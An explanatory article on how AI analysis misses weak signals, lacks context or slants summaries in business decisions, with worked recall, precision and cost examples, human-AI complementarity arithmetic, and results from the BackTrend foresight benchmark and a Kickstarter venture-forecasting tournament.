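# Where human judgement adds value over AI analysis in business decisions

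## What AI analysis can miss and how a miss is measured

Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) for much of the reading and estimating that comes before a business decision. Software scans news and filings for developments that might matter, searches the firm's records, condenses long documents, forecasts sales and prices, and recommends what to do. People then accept, change or ignore the result. Whether their involvement improves the decision varies by task, and measuring this takes care because some failures of AI analysis leave little trace.

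AI analysis fails in three main ways. It can miss a weak signal, which is an early, faint or rare sign of a development that later proves important. It can lack context, meaning facts about the situation that change which decision is right. It can also produce a biased synthesis, which is a summary or recommendation that favours one reading through what it selects, omits or emphasises.

Most of this analysis is done with two types of system, predictive models and large language models. A predictive model estimates a number from past data. Given several years of loan records, for instance, it finds which features of borrowers were associated with default and estimates the probability that the next applicant will default. A large language model ("language model" for short) learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic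 Foresight of LLMs*, describe language models as an extension of predictive models. Early machine learning mapped inputs to outputs in well-defined numerical domains, while a language model learns to predict the next word in a sequence. Businesses use language models mainly to search and summarise, often with retrieval, in which a system searches documents and passes selected passages to the model. Managers can also ask a language model for a forecast, so the distinction between the two types depends on how they are used as much as on how they are designed.

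Errors in a forecast are easier to notice than omissions from a summary. If a sales forecast is 400 and actual sales are 150, the error is clear by the end of the day, whereas a summary that leaves out the one paragraph that mattered may look good for years.

### Weak signals

The idea of a weak signal comes from the oil crisis of the 1970s, when a small group of producing countries cut their output as a political weapon. Ansoff (1975), in *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, pointed out that most of the firms caught out by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, although commentators had blamed earlier corporate shocks on the lack of them. The embargo surprised even experts who had foreseen higher oil prices, as van Veen and Ortt (2021) recount in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*. A competent forecast based on past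 figures can still give no warning of a political decision with no precedent in those figures.

Ansoff proposed widening a firm's awareness of emerging developments instead of sharpening its predictions. He described knowledge of a threat as growing in steps. At first a manager senses only that some disruption is possible. Then the source becomes clear, followed by the threat's nature, gravity and timing. The manager has less time to respond at each step as the signal gets stronger.

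Later writers have not agreed on what makes a signal weak. Holopainen and Toivonen, in *Weak signals*, observe that the concept originally lacked an accurate definition. Van Veen and Ortt compared the descriptions in 68 papers and found that even the most common one appeared only five times. They propose that a signal is weak when it is far from the observer's frame of reference, which explains why the internet could be a strong signal to its inventors in the 1980s and a weak one to nearly everybody else. This definition also applies fairly well to software, if we treat the data behind a predictive model as its frame of reference. A narrower definition helps for testing. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts a research direction as a weak signal if it drew little attention at first and later grew exponentially in prominence.

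People miss weak signals too. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, watched a video of the iPhone's launch in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. Van Veen and Ortt say he did so because he was unaware of the subscription model that would get it widely adopted. Drawing in part on Ilmola and Kuusi's *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (2006), they describe three filters between a sign and a response. Managers choose what to look at, interpret it through what they already believe, and lose more of it when they pass it on to colleagues. An AI scan can look beyond what managers choose to look at, but it doesn't stop a chief executive from dismissing what it finds.

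### Lost context

The standard example of lost context comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows him has just heard that he broke his leg. That fact overrides the prediction, however well the formula does on ordinary evenings. The formula's omission of broken legs is understandable, because so few people have just broken a leg on any given night that past data would barely show the effect.

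For example, a sandwich chain's model might predict from three years of sales that one branch will sell 400 sandwiches on Friday. The branch manager knows that the office building across the road will be closed that day. This is private information, meaning relevant knowledge that a person has and nobody has given to the AI system.

Meehl offered the broken leg as an exception to his main finding, that statistical methods predict better than clinicians do. In a 1996 preface, quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that later studies had overwhelmingly agreed, citing a meta-analysis of 136 of them. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, follows the evidence from parole studies in the 1920s to the present and limits it to problems with a small set of possible outcomes and machine-readable data. "Will this borrower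 default?" meets both conditions, but "What in this correspondence should worry the board?" has no short list of possible answers. The record in favour of formulas is therefore little evidence of how well a language model would answer the second question, or that the board would answer it better.

### Biased synthesis

A language model can have every relevant document and still give a slanted account of them. One cause is framing, the way a question is posed, including what it assumes and leaves out. Suppose a retailer is deciding whether to renew a supplier's contract, and its buyer asks a language model to summarise from the correspondence why the relationship has worked so well. The summary lists punctual deliveries and quick refunds but omits four emails about faulty goods, because nobody asked about faults. Each sentence is accurate, so a colleague who checks the summary against the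 emails sentence by sentence will find no error. To detect the bias, the colleague has to search the emails for relevant facts that the summary omits.

The sources can also slant the answer. If the retailer's file consists mostly of the supplier's quarterly reports, even a neutral question may produce much the same flattering picture. The text a language model was trained on is a source too. Csaszar and colleagues note that language models can reduce some human biases in certain workflows, but can also reproduce distortions in their training data and in prevailing narratives.

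The same bad outcome can come from any of these failures, and the remedy depends on which one occurred. Say the supplier goes bankrupt a month after the renewal. If the search ranked an early notice of late payments too low among thousands of documents for anyone to see it, the system missed a weak signal, and a more sensitive search might have helped. If the buyer heard about the late payments over the phone and never wrote it down, the system lacked context, and no search of the files would have found it. If the language model received the notice but left it out of the summary because the question was about strengths, the retailer needed to ask a better question.

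### Recall, precision and the cost of a miss

Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is close to useless for scoring a warning system when the events it should catch are rare. If 10 of 10,000 reports precede a serious loss, a filter that flags nothing misses all 10 but is still 99.9% accurate, because it classifies the other 9,990 correctly.

Two other measures, recall and precision, are based on the events themselves. Recall is the share of the items that matter that a system finds, and precision is the share of the items it reports that matter. Suppose a broad filter flags 400 of the 10,000 reports and catches 8 of the 10 that matter. Its recall is 8/10, or 80%, and its precision is 8/400, or 2%. It raises 392 false alarms and misses 2 real events, so it makes 394 mistakes and its accuracy is 96.06%, compared with 99.9% for a filter that flags nothing.

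F1 combines the two measures in one number. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

The broad filter's F1 score is 2 × 0.02 × 0.8 / 0.82, or about 3.9%. A simple average of 2% and 80% would be 41%, which is misleadingly high for a system whose alarms are nearly all false. F1 stays close to the lower figure, so a system has to do reasonably well on both to score well.

A business also has to assign a cost to each kind of mistake. Suppose reviewing one flagged report costs $100 and missing an event costs $1 million. The table also includes a narrow filter, which flags 10 reports and catches 5 events.

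| Filter | Reports flagged | Events caught | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 0% | undefined | 0% | $10 million |
| Broad | 400 | 8 | 96.06% | 80% | 2% | 3.9% | $2.04 million |
| Narrow | 10 | 5 | 99.9% | 50% | 50% | 50% | $5.001 million |

The broad filter costs $40,000 in reviews and $2 million for the two events it misses. The narrow filter costs more than twice as much despite a far better F1, because F1 weights recall and precision equally, while a miss here costs 10,000 times as much as a review. Accuracy does not distinguish the narrow filter from one that flags nothing, although their costs differ by almost $5 million.

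At these prices, though, using no filter is cheapest. Reading all 10,000 reports costs $1 million, and there are no losses to add if the reviewers recognise every warning. The broad filter leaves 9,600 reports unread with two events among them, so each unread report carries an expected loss of about $208. Reviewing it is therefore worthwhile at $100 but would not be at $300. These figures assume that reviewers don't tire and miss warnings. Each real warning they miss, whether among 392 false alarms or in the nine-thousandth report of the month, adds another $1 million.

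In practice, recall is much harder to observe than precision. A firm can measure precision by following up the alarms, but to measure recall it has to know what the filter missed, and that information is in the reports nobody read. Even if the firm read 500 of the 9,600 unflagged reports at random, it would have only about a one in ten chance of finding either of the two missed events. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from research topics that have already matured and listing the early signs that preceded them. They then score each system with F1 and with coverage, the share of the listed signs that it recovers.

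### Human alone, AI alone and both together

When an AI filter misses two events out of ten, a person would not necessarily have done better. They might have missed the same two, or four others. A fair comparison tests a human alone, AI alone and both together on the same cases. It should also judge them by the information available when they decided, a principle that *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes from earlier work on evaluating human-AI collaboration. Otherwise, a reviewer who has since read about a bankruptcy in the newspaper gets credit for predicting it.

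Firms hope for complementarity, in which human and AI together do better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it in terms of error, measured against what turned out to be true. The team's error must be smaller than both the person's and the AI's.

Suppose a person and an AI each make the same 100 decisions. Both are right on 60, only the AI is right on 20, only the person is right on 10, and both are wrong on 10. In total, the AI is right on 80 and the person on 70. The person avoids half of the AI's 20 errors, so the pair would be right on 90 if they could settle every disagreement correctly.

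In practice, the person usually settles disagreements. Suppose the person sees the AI's answers before making the final decisions and changes nothing where the two agree. Of the 20 cases in which only the AI was right, the person accepts its answer in 8 and overrules it in 12. Of the 10 in which only the person was right, the person keeps their own answer in 9 and switches to the AI's in 1. With the 60 cases both got right, the pair scores 60 + 8 + 9 = 77.

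The AI alone made 80 correct decisions, three more than the staff made when they reviewed its output. A company would miss this difference if it only compared its staff's results without and with the tool, which rose from 70 to 77, or only counted the nine AI errors its staff caught.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi prove the general rule behind this arithmetic in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026). An override is a human change to a decision, or to an input, that an algorithm has set. If the AI is more accurate than the person, and any answer they agree on is kept, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when more overrides correct an AI error than spoil a right answer. In the example, 9 overrides correct an error and 12 spoil a right answer. In Meehl's terms, the person has to spot real broken legs more often than imaginary ones. This condition is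 hard to meet in practice, and the pair beat both members in only three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined.

The single case in which the person was right but gave way to the AI is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. To detect it, a study has to record the person's own answer before the AI's answer appears, as all seven of those studies did. If a study records only the final decision, nobody can tell whether a reviewer gave up a correct view or would have been wrong anyway. The opposite habit, keeping one's own wrong answer when the AI has the right one, caused far more errors in the example, with 12 cases to 1.

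### Knowing more and judging better

People may improve on an AI system because they have information it lacks or because they judge the same information better. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) credits earlier work by Hemmer and colleagues with naming these two sources of complementarity information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) also lists different objectives and different models of the world, and argues that one should identify the concrete source of an advantage before assuming that a combination will have an advantage.

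Judgement and private information call for different tests. If human and AI receive identical information, a difference in their results reflects judgement. Csaszar and colleagues compared managers and language models this way, so their comparison cannot show what an insider's knowledge would be worth. To measure the value of private information, one can add the missing fact to the system's input and rerun the analysis. The sandwich chain, for example, could add the fact that the offices will be closed on Friday. If the forecast then falls to about the manager's figure, the manager's advantage lay in the information, and the chain could capture it in future with a form on which branches report local closures. If the forecast barely moves, the manager is also better at working out what a closure means for sales, which a form would not capture.

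Much private information is hard to write down, and people often do not know whether the system already has it. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) describes field research on child-welfare call workers who used AI recommendations. By drawing on other sources of information, these workers were more likely to avoid errors of omission, cases they would have missed by relying on the AI alone. But in interviews, call screeners said they were unsure which information the model had. In a business, the same uncertainty can make an otherwise sensible override wrong. If head office has already entered a closure into the model, a branch manager who cuts the forecast because of it counts the closure twice and orders too few sandwiches.

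## Finding early research trends: the BackTrend test

BackTrend, a benchmark that Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, measures how many weak signals AI systems miss. The team took 25 topics that were well established in AI research by 2024 and searched the earlier literature for small research directions that later became important to those topics. Seven AI systems then tried to name the same directions without using evidence from after 2023. The best system found fewer than one in five.

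### From 25 topics to 66 signals

The topics come from a 2024 report on weak signals by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They range from large language models to masked face recognition. The team collected about 278,000 papers on these topics from 2019 to 2024. They then used a language model to extract up to two research directions from every abstract dated 2023 or earlier. A direction could be a problem, such as privacy leaks from language models, or a method. Software merged directions that meant nearly the same thing, which left 133,426 candidates.

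One of them was retrieval-augmented language models, which receive search results along with the question. Abstracts used various names for the idea, and the software merged these into one candidate. Zhou and colleagues use this candidate to illustrate the remaining steps.

They measured how much attention each candidate received in each year as a share of the topic's papers:

frequency = n / N,

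where n is the number of that year's papers that support the candidate and N is the number of all papers they retrieved on the topic for that year. Survey papers count in neither number, because a single survey touches on many directions at once.

A share is more informative than a count when the whole field is growing. For example, client drift is a problem in federated learning, in which many devices or organisations train one model without pooling their data. The number of papers about client drift grew, but its frequency within one of the 25 topics went from 0.32% to 0.41% and back to 0.33%, so research on it grew only about as fast as its field.

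The 2024 count works differently because research directions often change name as they mature. A 2024 paper supports a candidate if it cites at least one of the candidate's papers from 2019–2023, whatever words it uses. The 2024 figure therefore isn't fully comparable with the earlier ones. For example, a paper that cites early work on retrieval in passing still counts, even if it is about something else.

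A candidate then had to pass four filters:

- An exponential curve fitted to its frequencies, from some starting year up to 2023, has to slope upwards.
- The growth has to last. For a problem, the 2023 frequency must be at least 80% of the highest level since the starting year. For a method, no year may fall below 80% of the year before, unless the year before had at most one paper.
- The candidate has to have been faint beforehand. Its frequency before the starting year cannot exceed the starting year's level or 60% of the 2023 level, whichever is higher.
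- Its frequency in 2024 has to be at least 1.2 times its highest level in 2019–2023.

Relative to its 2023 level, the frequency of retrieval-augmented language models was 0.03 in 2019, 0.17 in 2020, 0.25 in 2021, 0.45 in 2022 and 1 in 2023. The candidate satisfies the conditions on the early period because its frequency started low and grew every year. In 2024 it reached 2.95, far above the required 1.2.

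Only 125 candidates passed all four filters. Two AI researchers on the team independently checked each one and kept 66, of which 34 are problems and 32 are methods. They agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. One rejected candidate, transparent face masks, was a physical object and not a line of research. The other 58 lacked a convincing rise, often because they had only one or two papers a year, with none in some years in between. Retrieval-augmented language models was one of eleven signals kept for large language models. Seven topics ended up with no signal.

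### Scores by type of system

Each system received the name of the mature topic and had to list at least ten problems or methods from 2019–2023 that later became important to that topic, with the most confident answers first. Plain language models answered from their training alone. Retrieval systems also received the 50 most relevant papers from before 2024, and research agents ran their own searches over several rounds. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether each answer named the same specific direction as a signal on the list, and answers that were only related did not count. Two members of the team also scored the answers by hand.

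| System | Type | F1 | Signals covered by first ten answers | F1 from human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Plain | 10.1% | 18.5% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 5.7% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Plain | 5.3% | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | Retrieval | 6.6% | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Retrieval | 4.4% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| DR-Tulu-8B | Research agent | 6.0% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| Tongyi-DR-30B | Research agent | 5.6% | 10.4% | 6.0% |

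No type of system clearly beats the others, but the retrieval systems and research agents ran on small models, with 8 or 30 billion parameters, while the plain models were much larger. We therefore can't tell from the table whether retrieval helps, and we can infer little about how the strongest systems of autumn 2026 would do with good search tools.

The request for at least ten answers also makes the F1 scores look worse than they are. The 66 signals fall into 30 lists, each covering the problems or the methods for one topic, so the average list has only 2.2 signals. A system that gave ten answers and found both signals on a list of two, with one answer each, would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 20% and an F1 of 33%. Compared with 33%, 10.1% is still poor. Coverage doesn't penalise extra answers, so the 18.5% is a better guide to how much the best system missed.

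All seven systems had higher F1 scores for naming problems than for naming methods. DeepSeek-R1 scored 14.1% on problems and 5.4% on methods. Zhou and colleagues write that coverage was also higher for problems, but in their table three of the seven systems covered slightly more of the methods than of the problems.

### What the wrong answers looked like

Many of GPT-5.4's wrong answers were nearly right. The team sorted the errors into four types, the first of which is topic drift, where the answer moves to a neighbouring subject. For trustworthy AI, most of the signals concerned users, such as how to measure their trust and how far they should rely on a system. None of GPT-5.4's 13 answers matched. Its list opened with "robustness under distribution shift" and "uncertainty calibration", which are about how well an AI system itself performs.

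A granularity mismatch is an answer at the wrong level of detail. For attention mechanisms in image recognition, the signals were families of model designs, such as hierarchical vision transformers, but GPT-5.4's top answers were small components, such as "lightweight channel–spatial gating modules".

A lexical near-miss is an answer that uses similar words but describes different research. The signals for masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words, included masked video modelling. All 14 of GPT-5.4's answers were about training exercises for language models. One of them, "multimodal masking objectives", had similar wording but named a different research direction.

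Coverage failure means finding part of the set and missing the rest. In machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model, the two problem signals were unlearning in federated systems and in models of networks. GPT-5.4 ranked the federated problem ninth and never mentioned networks. For large language models, it found two of the five problems but ranked them tenth and eleventh, behind familiar worries such as hallucination. A manager who read only the top five would have seen none of these problems.

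Some of the unmatched answers may be real signals that the reference list lacks. Two team members looked at 100 of them without seeing the list; one judged 57% plausible and the other 49%. Plausibility is a much lower standard than passing the four filters, so these ratings don't show that half the unmatched answers are real signals. They do suggest that many of the wrong answers will look reasonable to anyone reviewing a list of such answers at work, which makes the review difficult.

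Every system also gave answers on all seven topics for which the list had no signals. They gave an average of 6.1 answers per topic, although the request for at least ten will have encouraged this.

### What more searching improved

Extra papers helped the smaller retrieval system, Qwen3-8B. Its F1 rose from 2.7% with 10 papers to 4.4% with 50, and its coverage rose from 9.3% to 12.7%. Qwen3-30B's F1 fell from 5.2% with 10 papers to 3.5% with 30, then rose to 6.6% with 50, while its coverage stayed at about 10%.

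Letting a research agent search made a bigger difference. Tongyi's coverage was 6.6% without search, 16.6% with up to three rounds and 18.2% with up to eight, but fell to 10.4% with no limit. F1 also peaked at eight rounds, at 7.9%. The drop in coverage was about five signals out of 66, so eight may not be the exact optimum, but unlimited searching clearly didn't solve the problem of low coverage.

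Zhou and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is picking the right level of abstraction, more than access to evidence. A simpler explanation is that the systems may mainly have lacked frequency counts. A rise in frequency shows up across thousands of papers and can't be seen in the 50 that a retrieval system received. Only the last of the four filters used to select the 66 signals relies on data from 2024, so a program that applied the other three to all the papers up to 2023 would have listed all 66, along with an unknown number of candidates that later faded. The team left traditional counting methods out of the comparison because the output of those methods doesn't fit the format of the task.

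### Hindsight, training data and a single field

BackTrend is easier than real foresight in one respect, because every system started with information about which topics were going to mature. Someone scanning for trends in 2023 would not have had that information.

The test is harsher in another respect, because a sensible forecast can still count as wrong. Contrastive pretraining trains image models by having them tell matching images from non-matching ones. Within one of the 25 topics, on a particular family of image models, it grew from 1 paper in 2019 to 65 in 2023, or 11% of that year's papers. Its frequency fell by about 90% the following year because researchers had moved the method to a different family of models. BackTrend lists no signal for the topic. A firm that had backed contrastive pretraining in 2023 would have been right about the method, and its only mistake would have been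 about which models would use it.

The filters also remove the faintest signals. One narrow line of research, on reasoning with text and images in specialist domains, had a single paper in 2023 and 18 papers citing it in 2024. The team excluded it because one paper can't show a trend, and the same topic had almost 4,000 candidates whose papers all came from a single year. A forecaster would have had no basis in the record for choosing among them. The rule is fair for a benchmark, but it limits BackTrend to signals that already had some publication history, and early warnings in Ansoff's sense can be much fainter.

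The models may also have learned from their training data how the topics turned out. The prompt instructed the plain language models not to use later evidence, but nothing else prevented them from doing so. Retrieval systems and agents could not search papers from after 2023, but a search filter doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Such knowledge would raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are low. It could affect the ranking, though, since the top system was one that answered from memory.

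All 25 topics belong to AI research, and 20 of the 66 signals come from topics in federated learning. AI researchers publish quickly and openly, so early signs of a trend appear in abstracts that software can search. A supplier's cash problems or a regulator's change in attitude may leave no searchable public record.

### No human took the test

People checked the signals and judged the answers, but no human forecaster attempted the task. The low scores show that these seven systems did the task badly, but they are no evidence that people would do better. In a separate study, Csaszar and colleagues had managers and language models rank the same new ventures, and the best models did better than the managers.

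Testing people now would not be straightforward, because an AI researcher in 2026 also knows what happened in 2024. For a fair comparison, people and AI systems would have to record forecasts based on the same papers before the outcome was known, and it would then take several years to check them.

### AI and human horizon scanning

Companies and public bodies use horizon scanning to search systematically for weak signals, the early signs of change. AI is already common in this work. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports a survey of 167 foresight experts in 55 countries, two-thirds of whom used AI in some part of it. The survey did not measure how well the AI performed. Comparisons of people with software are harder to find, partly because most automated scanning, as Bengston notes, already combines the two, with software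 finding possible signals and analysts examining and ranking them.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a case study of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory by the civil service's Analysis Function, *Innovative Horizon Scanning Identifies the Science and Technology of the Future*. The laboratory's analysts used to read up to 800 articles a month, and about 1% of them, or eight in a busy month, contained something they could act on. The laboratory then built a system that sorts more than 300,000 articles a month. It groups papers by subject, looks for ones with few links to the rest, filters them by date and by more than 200 key phrases, and has a language model assess what is left. The share of useful articles among those that reach the analysts has risen to "up to 40%".

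This is a large gain in precision, even if 40% is the best case and the figures are the laboratory's own. The case study doesn't estimate recall, so we don't know how many important articles the software discards. The old method must have missed a lot too, since 800 articles are less than 0.3% of 300,000. The case study also compares analysts alone with analysts using the software, so it doesn't show how the software would do without them or whether their final selection improves on the software's ranking.

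A British health-scanning centre has tested recall more directly. Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, describe a tool that takes at least three documents analysts have marked as relevant and ranks similar ones first. On past scans, it could in theory have cut reading by about 65% while finding 95% of the relevant documents. But reviewers don't know when they have reached 95%, and when the team added an algorithm to decide when to stop, the saving fell to 20%. The test also treats the analysts' original decisions as correct, so anything important that the tool found and they had overlooked would count as an error. It can therefore show how well the software reproduces a human scan, but not which of the two is better.

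Ranking by similarity is weak at finding developments unlike anything the analysts have marked before, and key phrases have a related weakness. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* used a panel of experts. It says that experts can draw on information that isn't online yet and raise issues for which no keywords exist, while automated scanning covers more ground more systematically. This is a reasonable description of the trade-off, but the study did not compare the panel's performance with that of software.

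Language models may also favour what is already widely discussed. CREAF (2023), an ecological research centre in Catalonia, described a comparison of 100 research questions for plant science from ChatGPT with 100 that scientists had set earlier. ChatGPT's questions put less emphasis on climate change and carbon capture, and the researchers saw a bias towards the most abundant content. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, asked Microsoft's Copilot in 2024 for early signs of disease outbreaks and then for signs that an outbreak would spread, and got practically identical answers. Both examples involve old models, and neither checks the answers against later events, but GPT-5.4's results in BackTrend look similar, because it tended to list familiar worries first.

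If the output is mostly familiar, its value depends on who reads it. Venugopal (2025), in *Revisiting Ansoff’s weak signal theory*, interviewed foresight experts and observed people working with machine-generated material. The machines did not seem to help experts detect signals, as the experts appeared to know much of the material already, but novices benefited somewhat. The habits of attention and belief that make managers overlook signals persisted, and the machines seemed to amplify them. These are impressions from case studies and interviews, and the study did not count the signals that either group caught or missed.

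## Predicting which ventures succeed: the Kickstarter tournament

No person took the BackTrend test, but Csaszar and colleagues asked both people and language models to predict which of 30 projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where entrepreneurs ask the public to fund new products. The best model put 79% of the pairs of projects in the right order, and the best person 67%. This is strong evidence against the idea that experienced people are generally better than AI at judging a venture's prospects.

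### The projects and the forecasters

All 30 projects were American technology ventures seeking at least $10,000. They launched after the models' training data ended, so no model could have learned the results in training. The forecasters worked between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the team posted the predictions online before the outcomes were public. Most campaigns had been running for weeks, so backers had already pledged some of the money, but the forecasters could not see the totals.

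They read anonymous summaries instead of the real project pages. GPT-5 wrote a summary of about 500 words for each page, covering the product, team, stage of development and risks. The summaries left out the project's name, funding goal, money raised so far and any comments from backers.

Each of 19 language models read two project summaries at a time, wrote about 300 words of analysis and predicted which project would raise more money. The 30 projects formed 435 pairs. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, in case it tended to favour the project that came first. This made 870 comparisons per model. Each project appeared in 58 of them, and its number of wins determined its place in that model's ranking.

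The human forecasters were 346 managers recruited through the survey site Prolific and three investors with MBA training. Together, the managers covered the same 870 comparisons, but each made only three. Their choices were combined into one ranking, so there is a score for the managers as a group but not for any individual manager.

The investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme who had previously worked in fields such as venture capital and consulting. Each ranked all 30 summaries on paper, on camera and without software. This was arguably harder than the models' task, because Csaszar and colleagues had the models compare summaries in pairs to avoid the errors that come with ranking everything at once.

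### Rank correlation and pairs in the right order

The study's main measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the predicted ranking with the actual one. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual rank. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0. With 30 projects, a correlation of 0.74 means that predictions were typically off by about 6 places (the square root of the average d²). At 0.45 the typical error is about 9 places, and for a random ranking it is about 12.

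The share of pairs in the right order is easier to picture than rank correlation, but it counts every misordered pair equally. Suppose four projects finish in the order A, B, C, D. One forecaster predicted B, A, D, C and another predicted A, D, B, C. Both got four of the six pairs right, but the first has a rank correlation of 0.6 and the second has 0.4. The second scores lower because it put D two places too high, and the formula squares the gap between each project's predicted and actual rank.

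### Results

| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random ranking | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Even the average correlation across the 19 models, 0.51, was higher than the best investor's score. However, some well-regarded models did poorly, including the two Claude models, which came near the bottom of the group.

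The last column shows the money raised by each forecaster's top five projects as a share of the money raised by the actual top five. The managers' share was 85%, about the same as the successful models' and far higher than any investor's, even though most of the managers' ranking was close to random.

This measure depends almost entirely on two products. A finger-worn computer controller raised $481,926 and a modular vacuum cleaner raised $428,684, together accounting for 69% of the money the 30 projects raised. A forecaster who left either out of the top five could have captured at most about two-thirds. Eleven models and the managers chose both, while eight models and all three investors missed at least one. An investor's profit usually depends on finding a few big winners, so this column may matter more in practice than the correlation. But with only two big winners, luck could explain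 a lot of the results.

### How certain the estimates are

The study is smaller than its 870 comparisons suggest, because they all concern the same 30 projects. Csaszar and colleagues therefore estimated how much the results depended on which projects were in the sample. They drew 30 projects at random from the list, allowing repeats, and recalculated every score, doing this 10,000 times.

Gemini's lead over the managers was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor (p = 0.063) was significant at the looser 0.10 threshold the team used, but not at the usual 0.05. The managers and the weakest investor had correlations below about 0.31, which could be due to chance, so there is no good evidence that they could rank the projects at all.

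Picking the best of 19 models after seeing the results also overstates that model's ability. The team's second sample, of 26 projects that closed in November and December 2025, helps to correct for this. Gemini's correlation fell to 0.63, while a version of GPT-5 with more time to reason scored 0.69. These are still high, especially as more of the projects had nearly identical results, which made them harder to rank. No people took part in the second round, though, so it confirms that the models can do the task but provides no new evidence about how well people do it.

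Three investors are also too few to represent the profession. Smelser (2026), in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, reports Csaszar's caution that everyone knew Garry Kasparov was the best human chess player when a computer beat him in 1997, but nobody knows who the best forecaster of new ventures is. The study was still a working paper when the University of Michigan publicised it in May 2026, and the second sample is the only known attempt to repeat it.

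### Combining people and models

Csaszar and colleagues formed their human-AI teams after all the forecasts were in, by converting each forecaster's scores to a common scale, with the same average and spread, and adding them together. The person and the model had no access to each other's answers.

Gemini and the best investor together scored 0.67, lower than Gemini alone, and no other pairing of a person and a model did better than Gemini either. The three best models together also scored lower than Gemini, at about 0.69, and adding weaker forecasters lowered the score further. Only Gemini combined with GPT-5 Mini did better than Gemini alone, at 0.77, and that gain was well within the margin of error.

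A standard formula helps to explain why the investor lowered the score. If two forecasts have correlations r₁ and r₂ with the outcome, and a correlation of a with each other, then adding them with equal weight gives roughly

r = (r₁ + r₂) / √(2(1 + a)).

The correlations between the investors and the top models ranged from about 0.2 to 0.58. With r₁ = 0.74, r₂ = 0.45 and a = 0.58, the formula gives 0.67, which matches the study's result. At a correlation of 0.58, the investor's forecast would have added almost nothing even with a smaller weight. But if another investor with the same accuracy had correlated with Gemini at only 0.2, the combined forecast would have scored about 0.77. A less accurate person can therefore improve a model's forecast if their mistakes differ enough from the model's.

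Csaszar and colleagues call their result an "augmentation trap". *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?*, a summary from NYU Stern, where Peterson teaches, describes it as a risk that human oversight makes AI decisions worse. But the experiment didn't test oversight. A reviewer can leave most of a model's ranking alone and change only the places where they know something specific, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. Averaging changes every project's score, whether or not the person has a reason to disagree. The result is a good argument against routinely blending human and AI scores, but only weak evidence about review.

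### Weighing many weak cues

Before the tournament, Csaszar and colleagues treated it as an open question whether AI would forecast better than people. The argument for AI is that it has fewer of the limits economists call bounded rationality. People have little time and memory for each project, have read only a small part of what might be relevant, and judge similar cases differently from day to day.

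Consistency matters most when a result depends on many weak cues, which are pieces of evidence only slightly related to the outcome. A Kickstarter summary contains many, such as a working prototype, an experienced founder or a crowded market. Unlike a weak signal, a weak cue can be easy to see and present in every case. No single cue is enough to predict the result, so the forecaster has to give each about the right weight every time.

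Suppose a manager's usual way of weighing the cues would produce judgements that correlate 0.6 with the outcome. But sometimes the manager is tired or has just read about a similar product that failed, so their actual judgements correlate only 0.7 with the ones their usual approach would produce. If the remaining variation is random, the judgements' correlation with the outcome drops to 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model that weighed the cues in the manager's usual way every time would keep the 0.6 correlation.

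The tournament's results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The three investors agreed only modestly with one another, while most versions of GPT-5 agreed closely, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. But closely related models can also share mistakes. The team ran four cheaper models ten times each on the second sample and combined the runs. This should have cancelled out random errors, but accuracy didn't improve on average. The remaining errors were mostly systematic, so a firm that screens every proposal with one model may repeat the same mistake across its portfolio.

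The evidence that broad knowledge improves forecasting is less clear. Models with higher scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions that need expert reasoning, tended to forecast better, but scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad academic knowledge, had no significant relationship with forecasting. These results are only suggestive because they cover just 19 models, all trained on far more text than any manager has read.

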